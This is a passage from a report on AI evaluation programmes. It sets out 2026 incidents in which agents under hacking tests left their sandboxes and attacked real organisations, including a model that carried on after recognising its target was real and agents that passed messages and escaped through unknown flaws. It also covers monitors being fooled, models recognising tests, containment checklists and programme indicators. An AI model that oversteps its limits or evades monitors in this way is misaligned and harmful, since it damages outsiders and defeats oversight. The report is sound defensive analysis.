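Until there are enough evaluators, some will have to turn down work. An evaluator that turns down a developer's request should let the developer disclose this publicly. Readers could then distinguish between a company that sought an outside assessment but found no evaluator available and one that never asked.

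## Preventing and handling accidents during tests

Evaluators who gain deeper access to a model also become responsible for what it does during tests. In 2026, models under test attacked real organisations, and in one case nobody noticed for about three months.

Evaluators normally run an AI agent in a sandbox, which AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes as an isolated environment that limits the model's access to outside systems. The isolation matters most in tests of hacking ability, because evaluators often switch off the filters that would stop the version customers use from attacking anyone. They also give the agent working tools and a goal that requires breaking into something. If the sandbox has an opening, the agent can use those tools on a real company. It may not recognise the company as real, because good tests contain realistic targets and the instructions may misstate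 or omit the limits.

### The accidents of summer 2026

On 25 July, AISI began a routine comparison of two simulated networks, running seven models on them 122 times in total. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff had deliberately left internet access on. On the morning of 28 July, security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour, but some of the activity had taken place up to three days earlier. In 10 of the runs, agents had gone outside the limits of the test, taking 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

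Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often either model would misbehave elsewhere, because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts, which later agents found and used. This also damaged the test, because the later agents were not solving the task alone.

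Irregular ran hacking tests for several developers in an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection but did. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had used this connection to break into a total of three organisations. In four, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and the model reached a database of real records. In another, the model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The earliest breach was in April. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had also attacked a real website during an Irregular test. Irregular attributed a similar breach by a Meta model to the same fault, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence*.

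It is still unclear how far the fault spread. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosed incidents to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says its three breaches involved three different scenarios. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused Irregular of "marketing spin". His criticism has some merit, because Irregular does not say how many runs ended in a real attack.

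OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during an internal test that allowed neither internet access nor contact between agents. The company had several warnings. The agents had reached the internet by 26 May and an internal team noticed, according to Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. OpenAI blocked that access, but the agents found other ways out. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents using an improvised message board. On-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. In early July, the agents' heavy use of a shared system caused an outage. The people in charge of the repair did not know about the message board, according to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*.

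### Comparing the causes

| Test | Intended limit | What went wrong | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Agents could attack only the simulated networks, but could download tools from the internet | The instructions did not explain what agents could do online, and nobody watched the runs live | General security monitoring, on the fourth day |
| Irregular | No internet access | The connection was open, and neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew | Anthropic's review in July, about three months after the earliest breach |
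| OpenAI | No internet access and no contact between agents | Agents exploited flaws in OpenAI's systems, and staff did not connect the warnings | Several signals from late May onwards |

No single remedy would have prevented all three incidents. AISI had a working sandbox but had intentionally given the agents a way to reach outsiders. Irregular's environment was open by mistake. OpenAI had closed the obvious routes, but its agents found others.

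Anthropic considers its cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its instructions told the models that they had no internet access. That reasonably describes how the attacks began, but it does not excuse everything the models did afterwards. In all four runs against the first company, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic rightly cautions that three uncontrolled cases cannot establish that newer models behave better.

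Tasks that the agents could not complete were a common trigger. In two of Anthropic's three cases, the model looked for other targets after it struggled to reach the intended one, and one model scanned about 9,000 of them. Some of AISI's instructions contained an error that led agents to believe the task had no permitted solution. OpenAI lists persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the causes of the Hugging Face break-in. A faulty task can therefore endanger outsiders as well as distort a score. Repairing the tasks would not have prevented every incident, though, because some of AISI's agents broke the limits even when they had the information to solve the task properly.

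### A readiness gate

A programme can turn these failures into a checklist that every high-risk test must pass before its first run. The person who approves the test should see evidence for each item, because Irregular's customers were assured of isolation and that assurance was wrong.

| Item | Evidence before the first run | Failure it would probably have caught or limited |
|---|---|---|
| Written limits | A list of permitted systems and internet uses, and a worked solution that stays within it | AISI's missing rules on internet use and its faulty instructions |
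| Proof of isolation | Failed attempts to reach the internet from every test machine, and an attack on the sandbox by skilled testers | Irregular's open connection; possibly the flaws that OpenAI's agents used |
| Credentials | A list of the accounts, passwords and keys that the agent may use, all limited to this test | The reuse of another agent's access key at AISI |
| Live monitoring | A staged breach that sets off an alert during a trial run | The delay of up to three days at AISI |
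| Stop conditions | A list of events that end the run automatically | OpenAI's decision to continue on 27 June |
| A person who can stop the run | A name and a deputy for every hour of the test, and a successful rehearsal | The failure to connect OpenAI's warnings |
| Contacts | Working contact details for the model's developer, the evaluator and the main services that an agent might reach | AISI's delay in telling OpenAI |
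| Run records | A trial search that finds every run with a given setting | Uncertainty about which customers' runs used Irregular's faulty environment |

Most of these items also appear in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), ten voluntary practices from three US government agencies. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

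Written limits on what a model may attack reduce the danger, as AISI's simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra showed, but they cannot contain a model. With limits in place, 2 in 500 runs still included an out-of-scope attack, and at that rate a programme of 5,000 runs would have about 20. The instructions also have to match the environment. If the model is told that it has no internet access when it does, it has a reason to treat every real company as part of the exercise.

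A team can start to **prove isolation** with a connection test, in which an engineer tries to reach an outside address from each machine. This takes minutes and would have exposed Irregular's fault. The team should repeat the test before every batch of runs, because settings change. It should also recheck the fictional names, as Irregular now plans to do, because somebody may have registered a matching web address since the last run.

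OpenAI's sandbox might have passed the connection test, because its agents escaped through flaws the company did not know about. The three US agencies therefore advise developers to assume that agents will often find such flaws, and to have both people and AI systems attack the controls first. They recommend using AI systems for this only where one that exceeded its limits could not harm critical systems.

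A team can limit the accounts it gives to an agent, but in these accidents the agents mostly used accounts they had created or passwords they had found elsewhere. A list of the accounts the team provides is still useful because a monitor can stop the run when the agent logs in with any other credentials.

**Live monitoring** works best in a sealed test. Such a test should have no outside traffic, so a monitor on the connection can treat any traffic as a fault without interpreting what the model is doing. Real attacks are otherwise hard to find. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Ordinary detection software also flags the attacks that the model is supposed to make, which obscures the real ones. Someone who read the transcripts of 1,000 randomly chosen runs from Anthropic's 141,006 would have had about a 4%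 chance of seeing any of the six that reached real organisations.

### Stopping a run

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide under pressure whether some strange behaviour justified ending a valuable test. A rule written beforehand would have made that decision for them. For the extortion test, the team could end an attempt automatically if:

- any machine connects to an address that is not on the permitted list;
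- the agent uses an account or key that the team did not supply;
- agents in separate attempts exchange messages;
- the model's reasoning suggests that a target may be real;
- a monitor fails, or the agent tampers with one.

The fourth condition could have ended Anthropic's four runs against the first company, since the model wrote down that its target was real. It will also cause false alarms, because models sometimes speculate about their surroundings. The team could afford these. If 2% of the 120 attempts stopped needlessly, the team would repeat two or three at $2,000 each.

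The stop should be automatic because people may react too slowly. OpenAI's agents did much of their work against Hugging Face within 13 hours, so an alert sent in the evening could have gone unread until most of the damage was done. The named person should investigate after the stop and decide whether the test can resume. When an evaluator runs a test for a developer, someone on each side should be able to end it without the other's agreement.

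That person should also receive every report of a near miss, which the US agencies define as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident without becoming one. At OpenAI, different people dealt with the signals in May, June and July. Someone who had seen all three might have realised that the agents kept getting out, but might still not have stopped the test.

### Telling the people affected

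Anthropic identified its three breaches on Friday 24 July and notified the organisations on Monday 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything. On 30 July it was still trying to reach the third. AISI found its problem on 28 July but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August, although one of OpenAI's models was involved.

OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga. He points out that organisations often keep security logs for 90 days. An organisation that did so and learned of a breach after 84 days would have six days left to save its evidence.

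Before a test, a team can find emergency contacts for the services through which an agent is likely to reach victims, such as code-hosting sites and software registries, even though it can't list every possible victim. It should also set a deadline for first notifying a victim, perhaps 24 hours after confirming that an agent entered an outside system. The first notice can give just the time of the attack, the address it came from and the passwords to change, so that the victim can start protecting itself before the team sends an explanation.

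The evaluator may also have to warn its other customers. Irregular informed OpenAI on 29 July, two days after Anthropic had notified Irregular. A commentary in SC Media argues that contracts should require such a warning whenever a customer's runs used a faulty environment, even if the fault was discovered in another customer's test. Many contracts cover only incidents in the customer's own project.

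To know whom to warn, the evaluator needs a record of each run. The commentary recommends recording:

- the date and the version of the test environment;
- the network access that was actually in force;
- the permitted targets;
- the model and its safeguard settings;
- whether other customers shared the environment;
- where the evaluator keeps the evidence.

These records let staff find the affected runs with a database search instead of reconstructing old settings from memory and whatever logs remain. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 90 days, its review on 23 July could not have covered anything before 24 April. A programme should keep records of high-risk tests for at least a year and restrict access to them, since they may contain working attacks and stolen data.

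### Realism and containment

AISI left internet access on because it wanted to measure what a capable human attacker could do with the model, and such an attacker would download tools. Irregular likewise argues that some scenarios lose realism without controlled internet access. The concern is legitimate because a test without internet access may understate a model's ability and lead a developer to release it with too little protection.

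An open letter with 499 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asks organisations to disconnect models with hacking abilities from the internet by default. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports that the signatories also want an international body to set containment standards. The US agencies recommend less strict controls, with a list of permitted addresses where possible and all traffic passing through a monitored gateway.

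Disconnecting the sandbox from the internet is the better default, because a team can usually supply what the agent needs in advance. For the extortion test, the team could copy common hacking tools and reference pages into the sandbox and build imitation websites for the fictional company. An outside evaluator may still need to connect to the developer's servers, where the model runs, but the gateway can block every other connection.

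The team should run the sealed test first. If the model takes control of the server in three networks, that result supports the claim, and live internet access would add nothing to the decision. If the model fails, the team can read the transcripts to see whether it lacked something available online. Adding the missing tool to the sandbox will often be enough. If the test still requires live access, the team can make a few attempts, one at a time, with a person watching who can cut the connection. If the team decides that this is too dangerous, it should report the sealed result as a lower bound on the model's capability.

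Permission for live access should cover one test of one model and then expire. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and acknowledges that it was too slow to revisit this judgement as models improved.

Internet access meant to improve a test can also spoil its results. InfoCom reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, got round the restrictions of its test environment and copied the answers from a public website.

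### Paused tests and new rules

The accidents interrupted a lot of sound testing. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. AISI stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Irregular paused the affected tests. These decisions were sensible while nobody knew which other environments had the same fault, but they also stopped evaluators from gathering evidence about new models. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, so a one-week pause could use up all the time available before a release. Better records of each run would let an evaluator pause only the tests that used the faulty settings.

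AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It is also building finer controls for its simulated networks, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. Anthropic promised more continuous monitoring of transcripts and closer checks on its suppliers. Irregular is expanding its manual reviews and has set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. Besides the continuous monitoring described earlier, OpenAI is isolating its sandboxes and restricting their internet access, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. In August, OpenAI promised to review how it and outside testers agree on limits, internet access, stop conditions and incident notification.

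Most of this evidence comes from the organisations that had the accidents. AISI and Anthropic both said they planned independent reviews by METR, which could check whether the new controls exist and whether they work.

NIST, the NSA and CISA published their incident practices on 16 October. Before agents restart after an incident, staff should confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls all work, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Senior leaders should also be satisfied with the level of risk. The practices are voluntary, so a developer or evaluator that wants them to bind both sides has to write them into its contracts.

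Irregular promised a white paper on how to run cyber evaluations safely, and OpenAI said it would take part. Irregular does not appear to have published it as of November 2026. The paper could be especially useful on monitoring, because Irregular has seen real attacks go unnoticed among simulated ones, and the US practices do not explain how to tell the two apart.

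## Choosing milestones and indicators

A testing programme's gradual loss of usefulness is harder to notice than an accident, because the team keeps running tests and writing reports. Managers can use milestones and indicators to catch it. A **milestone** is a dated event in a plan that someone can check, such as a decision by 30 June on whether to pay for a new test environment. An **indicator** is a quantity that the team tracks over time, such as the number of days it needs to test a new checkpoint.

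Some indicators measure the danger from a model, and others measure how well the programme is running. If a model's score on a hacking test rises from 40% to 60%, the risk has probably grown. If the team takes 30 days to produce that score instead of 15, the programme has slowed down. The two are easy to confuse. A drop from 12 jailbreaks found in one quarter to four in the next may mean that the safeguards have improved, but if the red team's hours also fell from 300 to 100, the rate of discovery stayed at four per 100 hours.

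### Milestones for uncertain work

The team developing the sabotage test described earlier could promise to finish a paper or complete 500 runs by 30 June. It could keep either promise without finding out whether its test works. A more useful milestone names a question, the evidence that would answer it and the decision that depends on the answer. For the scoring gate described earlier, it might read:

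"The programme head will decide by 30 June whether to pay for a realistic research environment. She will pay if two reviewers can find at least 16 of 20 planted cases of sabotage, with no more than two false alarms. If they can't, the team will propose another scoring method or stop."

The team reaches this milestone even if the reviewers find only five of the 20 planted cases, because the programme head can use that result to make her decision. If managers treated it as a failure, the team would be tempted to plant obvious sabotage, so someone outside the team should plant the cases. The milestone should also specify that the money stays unspent until the reviewers finish, so that late evidence doesn't lead to approval by default.

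For routine work, a finished product is a good milestone. For example, "All 120 transcripts reviewed by 12 May" gives the manager enough information, because nobody doubts that the review is possible.

### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic (2026) publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated safety goals with a log of changes. The company hopes public dates will act as a "forcing function" that gets its departments to work together. It redacts parts of the public version, but the board and all full-time employees can read the unredacted version. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the original wording of each goal the company has completed or changed.

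| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three experimental security projects | 1 April 2026 | Anthropic announced on 2 April that it had begun two |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Complete the first phase of a mock research environment with extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then declared broadly achieved |
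| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Declared broadly achieved in full |
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risks | 1 July 2026 | Declared met on 8 July |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved; retired on 19 October |
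| Develop an internal red-teaming method that matches or beats the bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |

The goal on customers' data is a good model for uncertain work. Anthropic promised that within six weeks of finishing the report it would either publish a new goal or announce that it wouldn't. Thirty-seven days later, it announced that it wouldn't, because it already had a major project under way and saw no benefit in another public date. Outsiders can check that Anthropic decided on time, but they can't judge the decision without the report.

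Anthropic moved the deadline for the mock research environment ten days before it was due, explaining that it wanted the same people to work on broader security improvements first. An explanation given before a deadline is more credible than one given afterwards. Anthropic's declaration of success is less convincing, because the project was supposed to include physical security controls and Anthropic acknowledges that it did not focus on them.

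The company missed part of the Constitution goal. It tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data against the Constitution, because the check had found nothing that existing reviews missed. That is a sensible reason to stop if the check works, but a check that can't detect violations would also find nothing. Planting known violations in the sample would show whether the check can detect them.

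Small changes in wording can loosen a goal as well. Anthropic originally planned to update the public Constitution within 90 days of relevant internal changes. In July it changed the start of the 90 days to the date it deploys a model trained on the new version. If that deployment comes four months after the internal change, the public could wait seven months instead of three.

The test for completing the red-teaming goal was a report on whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bug bounty. Anthropic set this test beforehand, which made it harder to claim success for a weaker result, though Anthropic was still the judge. More developers should also publish how confident they are of meeting each goal, as Anthropic did here. If a company is highly confident about 20 goals and misses 10 of them, readers will know to trust its next promise less.

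thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the Roadmap mostly "very high level" and sees nothing in it that is likely to bind Anthropic in an important way. He is right that the company can rewrite any goal. But the dates and the log let outsiders see when it does, which they could not do with an undated promise to improve security.

### What METR promised and delivered

METR publishes aims without dates, which suits research but makes it hard to tell whether anything is late. Its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) lists plans to assess the risk of losing control of AI across the industry, build longer tasks, expand a trial with software developers and measure how well automated monitors work.

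METR delivered the first risk assessment in May 2026, though it covered four companies rather than the whole industry. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) says that this work led METR to consider periodic assessments of a company much more promising for misalignment risks than assessments of a single model at its release. METR also delivered the longer tasks, but models soon nearly saturated them.

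The trial with developers shows why completing a study is a poor milestone. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. METR then started a larger trial, which by November 2025 had about 40 developers, up from 16, and had already tracked more tasks than the original. METR's *Progress Report December* (2026), which covers the winter, suggests that newer models did speed up the work. But by then some developers were refusing to take part, or withholding tasks, because they expected AI to make the work faster. Others ran agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on each task was no longer a useful measure. As a result, METR could not say how large the speed-up was, even with the larger trial. It is changing the trial and looking at alternatives, such as automated analysis of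 transcripts.

For monitoring, METR had hoped to find scaling laws, general rules for how a monitor's effectiveness changes with the strength of the models involved. It published early measurements in January. A METR researcher then attacked Anthropic's real monitors and disabled or fooled them with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the notes written while planning the attacks. METR's *Updates* report a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI in October. These exercises may be more useful to the two companies than a scaling law, but they are not the result METR set out to get.

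METR had also planned to start work on alignment safety cases in 2026, but its next two progress reports contain nothing about this work. An organisation can prevent such omissions by listing every aim from the previous report and marking each as met, changed, postponed or dropped.

### A small set of programme indicators

Most programmes could use the indicators below to track how well they are running. Each indicator needs a written definition, because small differences in what the team counts can change the figure a lot.

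| Indicator | Formula | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Threat coverage | Priority threats with a current test ÷ all priority threats | It ignores threats that nobody has listed, and a weak test counts as much as a strong one |
| Valid runs | Runs that survive review ÷ runs reviewed | Careless reviewers raise it |
| Time to result | Date of the reviewed result − date the team received the checkpoint | It leaves out tests that are still unfinished, and skipping checks improves it |
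| Distance to saturation | (Highest achievable score − best model's score) ÷ monthly gain | Progress can jump, and broken tasks lower the highest achievable score |
| Agreement between repeats | Tasks with the same verdict in two runs ÷ tasks run twice | A scoring program that is always wrong agrees with itself |
| Repairs confirmed | Findings fixed and successfully retested ÷ findings that need a fix | A rude reply counts as much as a stolen payment |
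| Missed failures | Serious failures found after release that tests should have caught | A low count may mean that nobody was looking |

Measured coverage can depend heavily on how an indicator defines a "current" test. Suppose a programme has 20 priority threats and one test for each of 16 of them. Counting every test gives 80% coverage. If models have saturated four of the tests and the team has not run another three on the newest model, only nine are current and coverage is 45%.

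A team can use a test's distance to saturation to decide when to start building its replacement. If the best model scores 70% and scores rise by six points a month, the test seems to have five months left. If 6% of the tasks are broken and can't be solved, it has only four. A team that needs six months to build a new test should have started two months ago.

When a model passes most tasks, agreement between repeated runs can overstate its consistency, because the runs will often agree by chance. If a model passes 90% of tasks in each of two runs, and its successes fall at random, the runs will agree on 82% of tasks (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An agreement of 85% is therefore only a sixth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

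The number of unfinished evaluations gives an early warning about delays. If a team has nine evaluations in progress and finishes 1.5 a week, each takes an average of six weeks (9 ÷ 1.5), by the same law that applied to the red team's leads. To bring the average down to four weeks, the manager could limit the team to six evaluations at a time or help it finish 2.25 a week. Individual evaluations can still differ widely from the average. With an average of six weeks, two-thirds of them might take two weeks and the rest 14.

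The calculation also assumes that the team starts evaluations about as fast as it finishes them. If it starts two a week, it will have 15 in progress after 12 weeks, and the newest will take about ten weeks to finish if the team works through them in order. The average time for finished evaluations will not reflect this delay until much later.

### Risk indicators tied to thresholds

A risk indicator is most useful when someone has to act once it reaches a set value. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) adapts a method for this from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A developer first sets its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. It then chooses **key risk indicators**, which measure the danger, and **key control indicators**, which measure how well the protections work. The developer pairs their thresholds, so that when a risk indicator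 reaches its threshold, the matching control indicator must reach its own.

In one fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, requires a specified level of security against theft. The aim is to keep the annual chance of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1%.

The extortion threat from earlier shows how the quantities depend on each other. Suppose criminals will attempt 1,000 attacks a year with the model's help:

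expected successes = attempts × model's success rate × share of attempts that safeguards fail to block

If the model succeeds in 4% of 1,000 attempts, there would be 40 successes without safeguards. A developer that tolerates two successes has to block 95% of attempts. If the next model succeeds in 8%, the developer has to block 97.5%. If it can't, Campos and colleagues would have it pause development. Without a written tolerance, the developer could keep blocking 95%, report that its safeguards were as effective as before, and let the expected number of successes double to four.

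The weakest figure is the 1,000 attempts, which is a guess about criminals. The formula also assumes that safeguards block skilled attackers as often as clumsy ones. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that linking test scores to real damage is still difficult. They suggest asking experts which tasks a model would need to complete to raise a criminal group's chances by a given amount. They also suggest tracking outside signs, such as growing criminal use of AI. A rough estimate is still worth writing down, because others can then challenge it.

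Indicators of misbehaviour are also hard to interpret when models can recognise tests. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which AI agents investigated 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looks fake. If a model misbehaves in 5% of runs in January and its successor in 1% in June, the successor may be better behaved or better at recognising tests. The team should report how often each model appeared to recognise the test alongside its rate of misbehaviour.

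### Outside grades

Outsiders also turn developers' safety work into indicators. Stelling and colleagues produced the low scores for safety frameworks described earlier by applying the method of Campos and colleagues. They scored each criterion from 0%, if the framework did not mention it, to 100%. A firm promise earned more than a phrase such as "we may consider". Finding risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process each counted for a quarter of the total.

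A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Companies could therefore improve a lot by copying one another. The largest gap was in governance, where the median was 20% and the best existing commitments would score 75%. Nearly all the companies scored zero on looking for previously unidentified kinds of risk.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers what companies do as well as what they promise. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. The table shows five companies that appear in both studies.

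| Company | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Framework grade (Future of Life Institute) | Risk assessment grade | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | D− | F |

The risk assessment grade is the most relevant to an evaluation programme because it covers tests of dangerous abilities, elicitation, outside testing and bug bounties, but it can't show whether a particular test works.

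Both studies have limits that matter to anyone using the grades. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, so a company could earn credit for a threshold that was far too high. They graded a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. They also work for SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. They disclose this and publish the reasons for every score, so readers can check the scores.

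The institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential, which hides how far they disagreed. Its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the survey. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method does not suit developers of models that anyone can download. Such a mismatch may explain part of its grade, but it hardly excuses a lack of published information.

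The individual criteria will be more useful to a programme manager than the totals. For example, the finding that companies rarely look for unfamiliar risks is a reason to check the programme's own budget for open-ended search.

### When a count becomes a target

People change their work to improve a metric that affects their pay or reputation. A red teamer with 400 hours might produce 200 variations on a known jailbreak, at two hours each, or ten new jailbreaks, at 40 hours each. If managers count successful attacks, the variations score 20 times higher, although the developer may learn almost nothing from them.

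Counting distinct weaknesses and giving more weight to severe ones would help, but it would also give testers a reason to exaggerate severity, so it becomes more important to have a second person confirm each rating. Other targets can discourage useful work: a target for confirmed repairs discourages people from reporting faults that are hard to fix, and one for missed failures discourages them from looking for failures after release.

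Managers can make such tricks less rewarding by reading indicators in pairs. If the time to a result falls from 20 days to 12 while the share of valid runs stays at 95%, the team may have become more efficient. Someone from another team should check 20 of the accepted runs to rule out careless reviewing. Managers can also pair confirmed repairs with the number of new findings, so that a team doesn't appear to be improving when it has stopped reporting faults.

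Keeping most indicators out of bonuses and performance reviews is also safer. A reviewer who loses money whenever a run is invalid will find fewer invalid runs. The developer can instead reward people who report serious failures, including those their own tests missed.

### From an indicator to a decision

Campos and colleagues warn that managers at each level of an organisation have reasons to pass on good news, so senior leaders may receive only a small part of the information they need. If each of three levels passes on 70% of the bad news it receives, the leaders hear about a third of it.

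Campos and colleagues recommend a risk register, open to all employees, that lists the person responsible for each risk, the level of risk before and after protections, the paired thresholds and the planned action. A transcript reviewer who knows that the safeguards blocked only 90% of attacks could check whether the register still lists 95%. The release lead should also attach a single page to the testers' recommendation, starting with every indicator that has crossed a threshold, because averages would hide them.

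Someone still has to act when a threshold is breached. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release. It also recommends removing the power of OpenAI's leaders to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. A developer that keeps such a power should at least record each use and the reason for it, and show the record to its board and outside evaluators.

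To tell whether an indicator changed a decision, readers need a threshold written before the test, a result that crossed it, and a departure from the existing plan. Public records rarely contain all three. OpenAI changed its plan when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but readers don't know which threshold the model missed or by how much. When Anthropic stopped its routine check of training data, it disclosed the result and the action, but not a rule set beforehand for when to stop.

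A decision log makes it easy to check whether indicators affect decisions. Each entry needs the date, the indicator, its threshold and value, what the developer had planned to do and what it did. If 30 releases went ahead on schedule even though 12 of them crossed a threshold, the thresholds are not affecting decisions. If none crossed a threshold, the thresholds might still affect decisions, but the log has no evidence either way. The programme head should then ask the decision-makers which value would make them delay a release. If they can't name one, the team should stop collecting the figure and spend the time reading transcripts.
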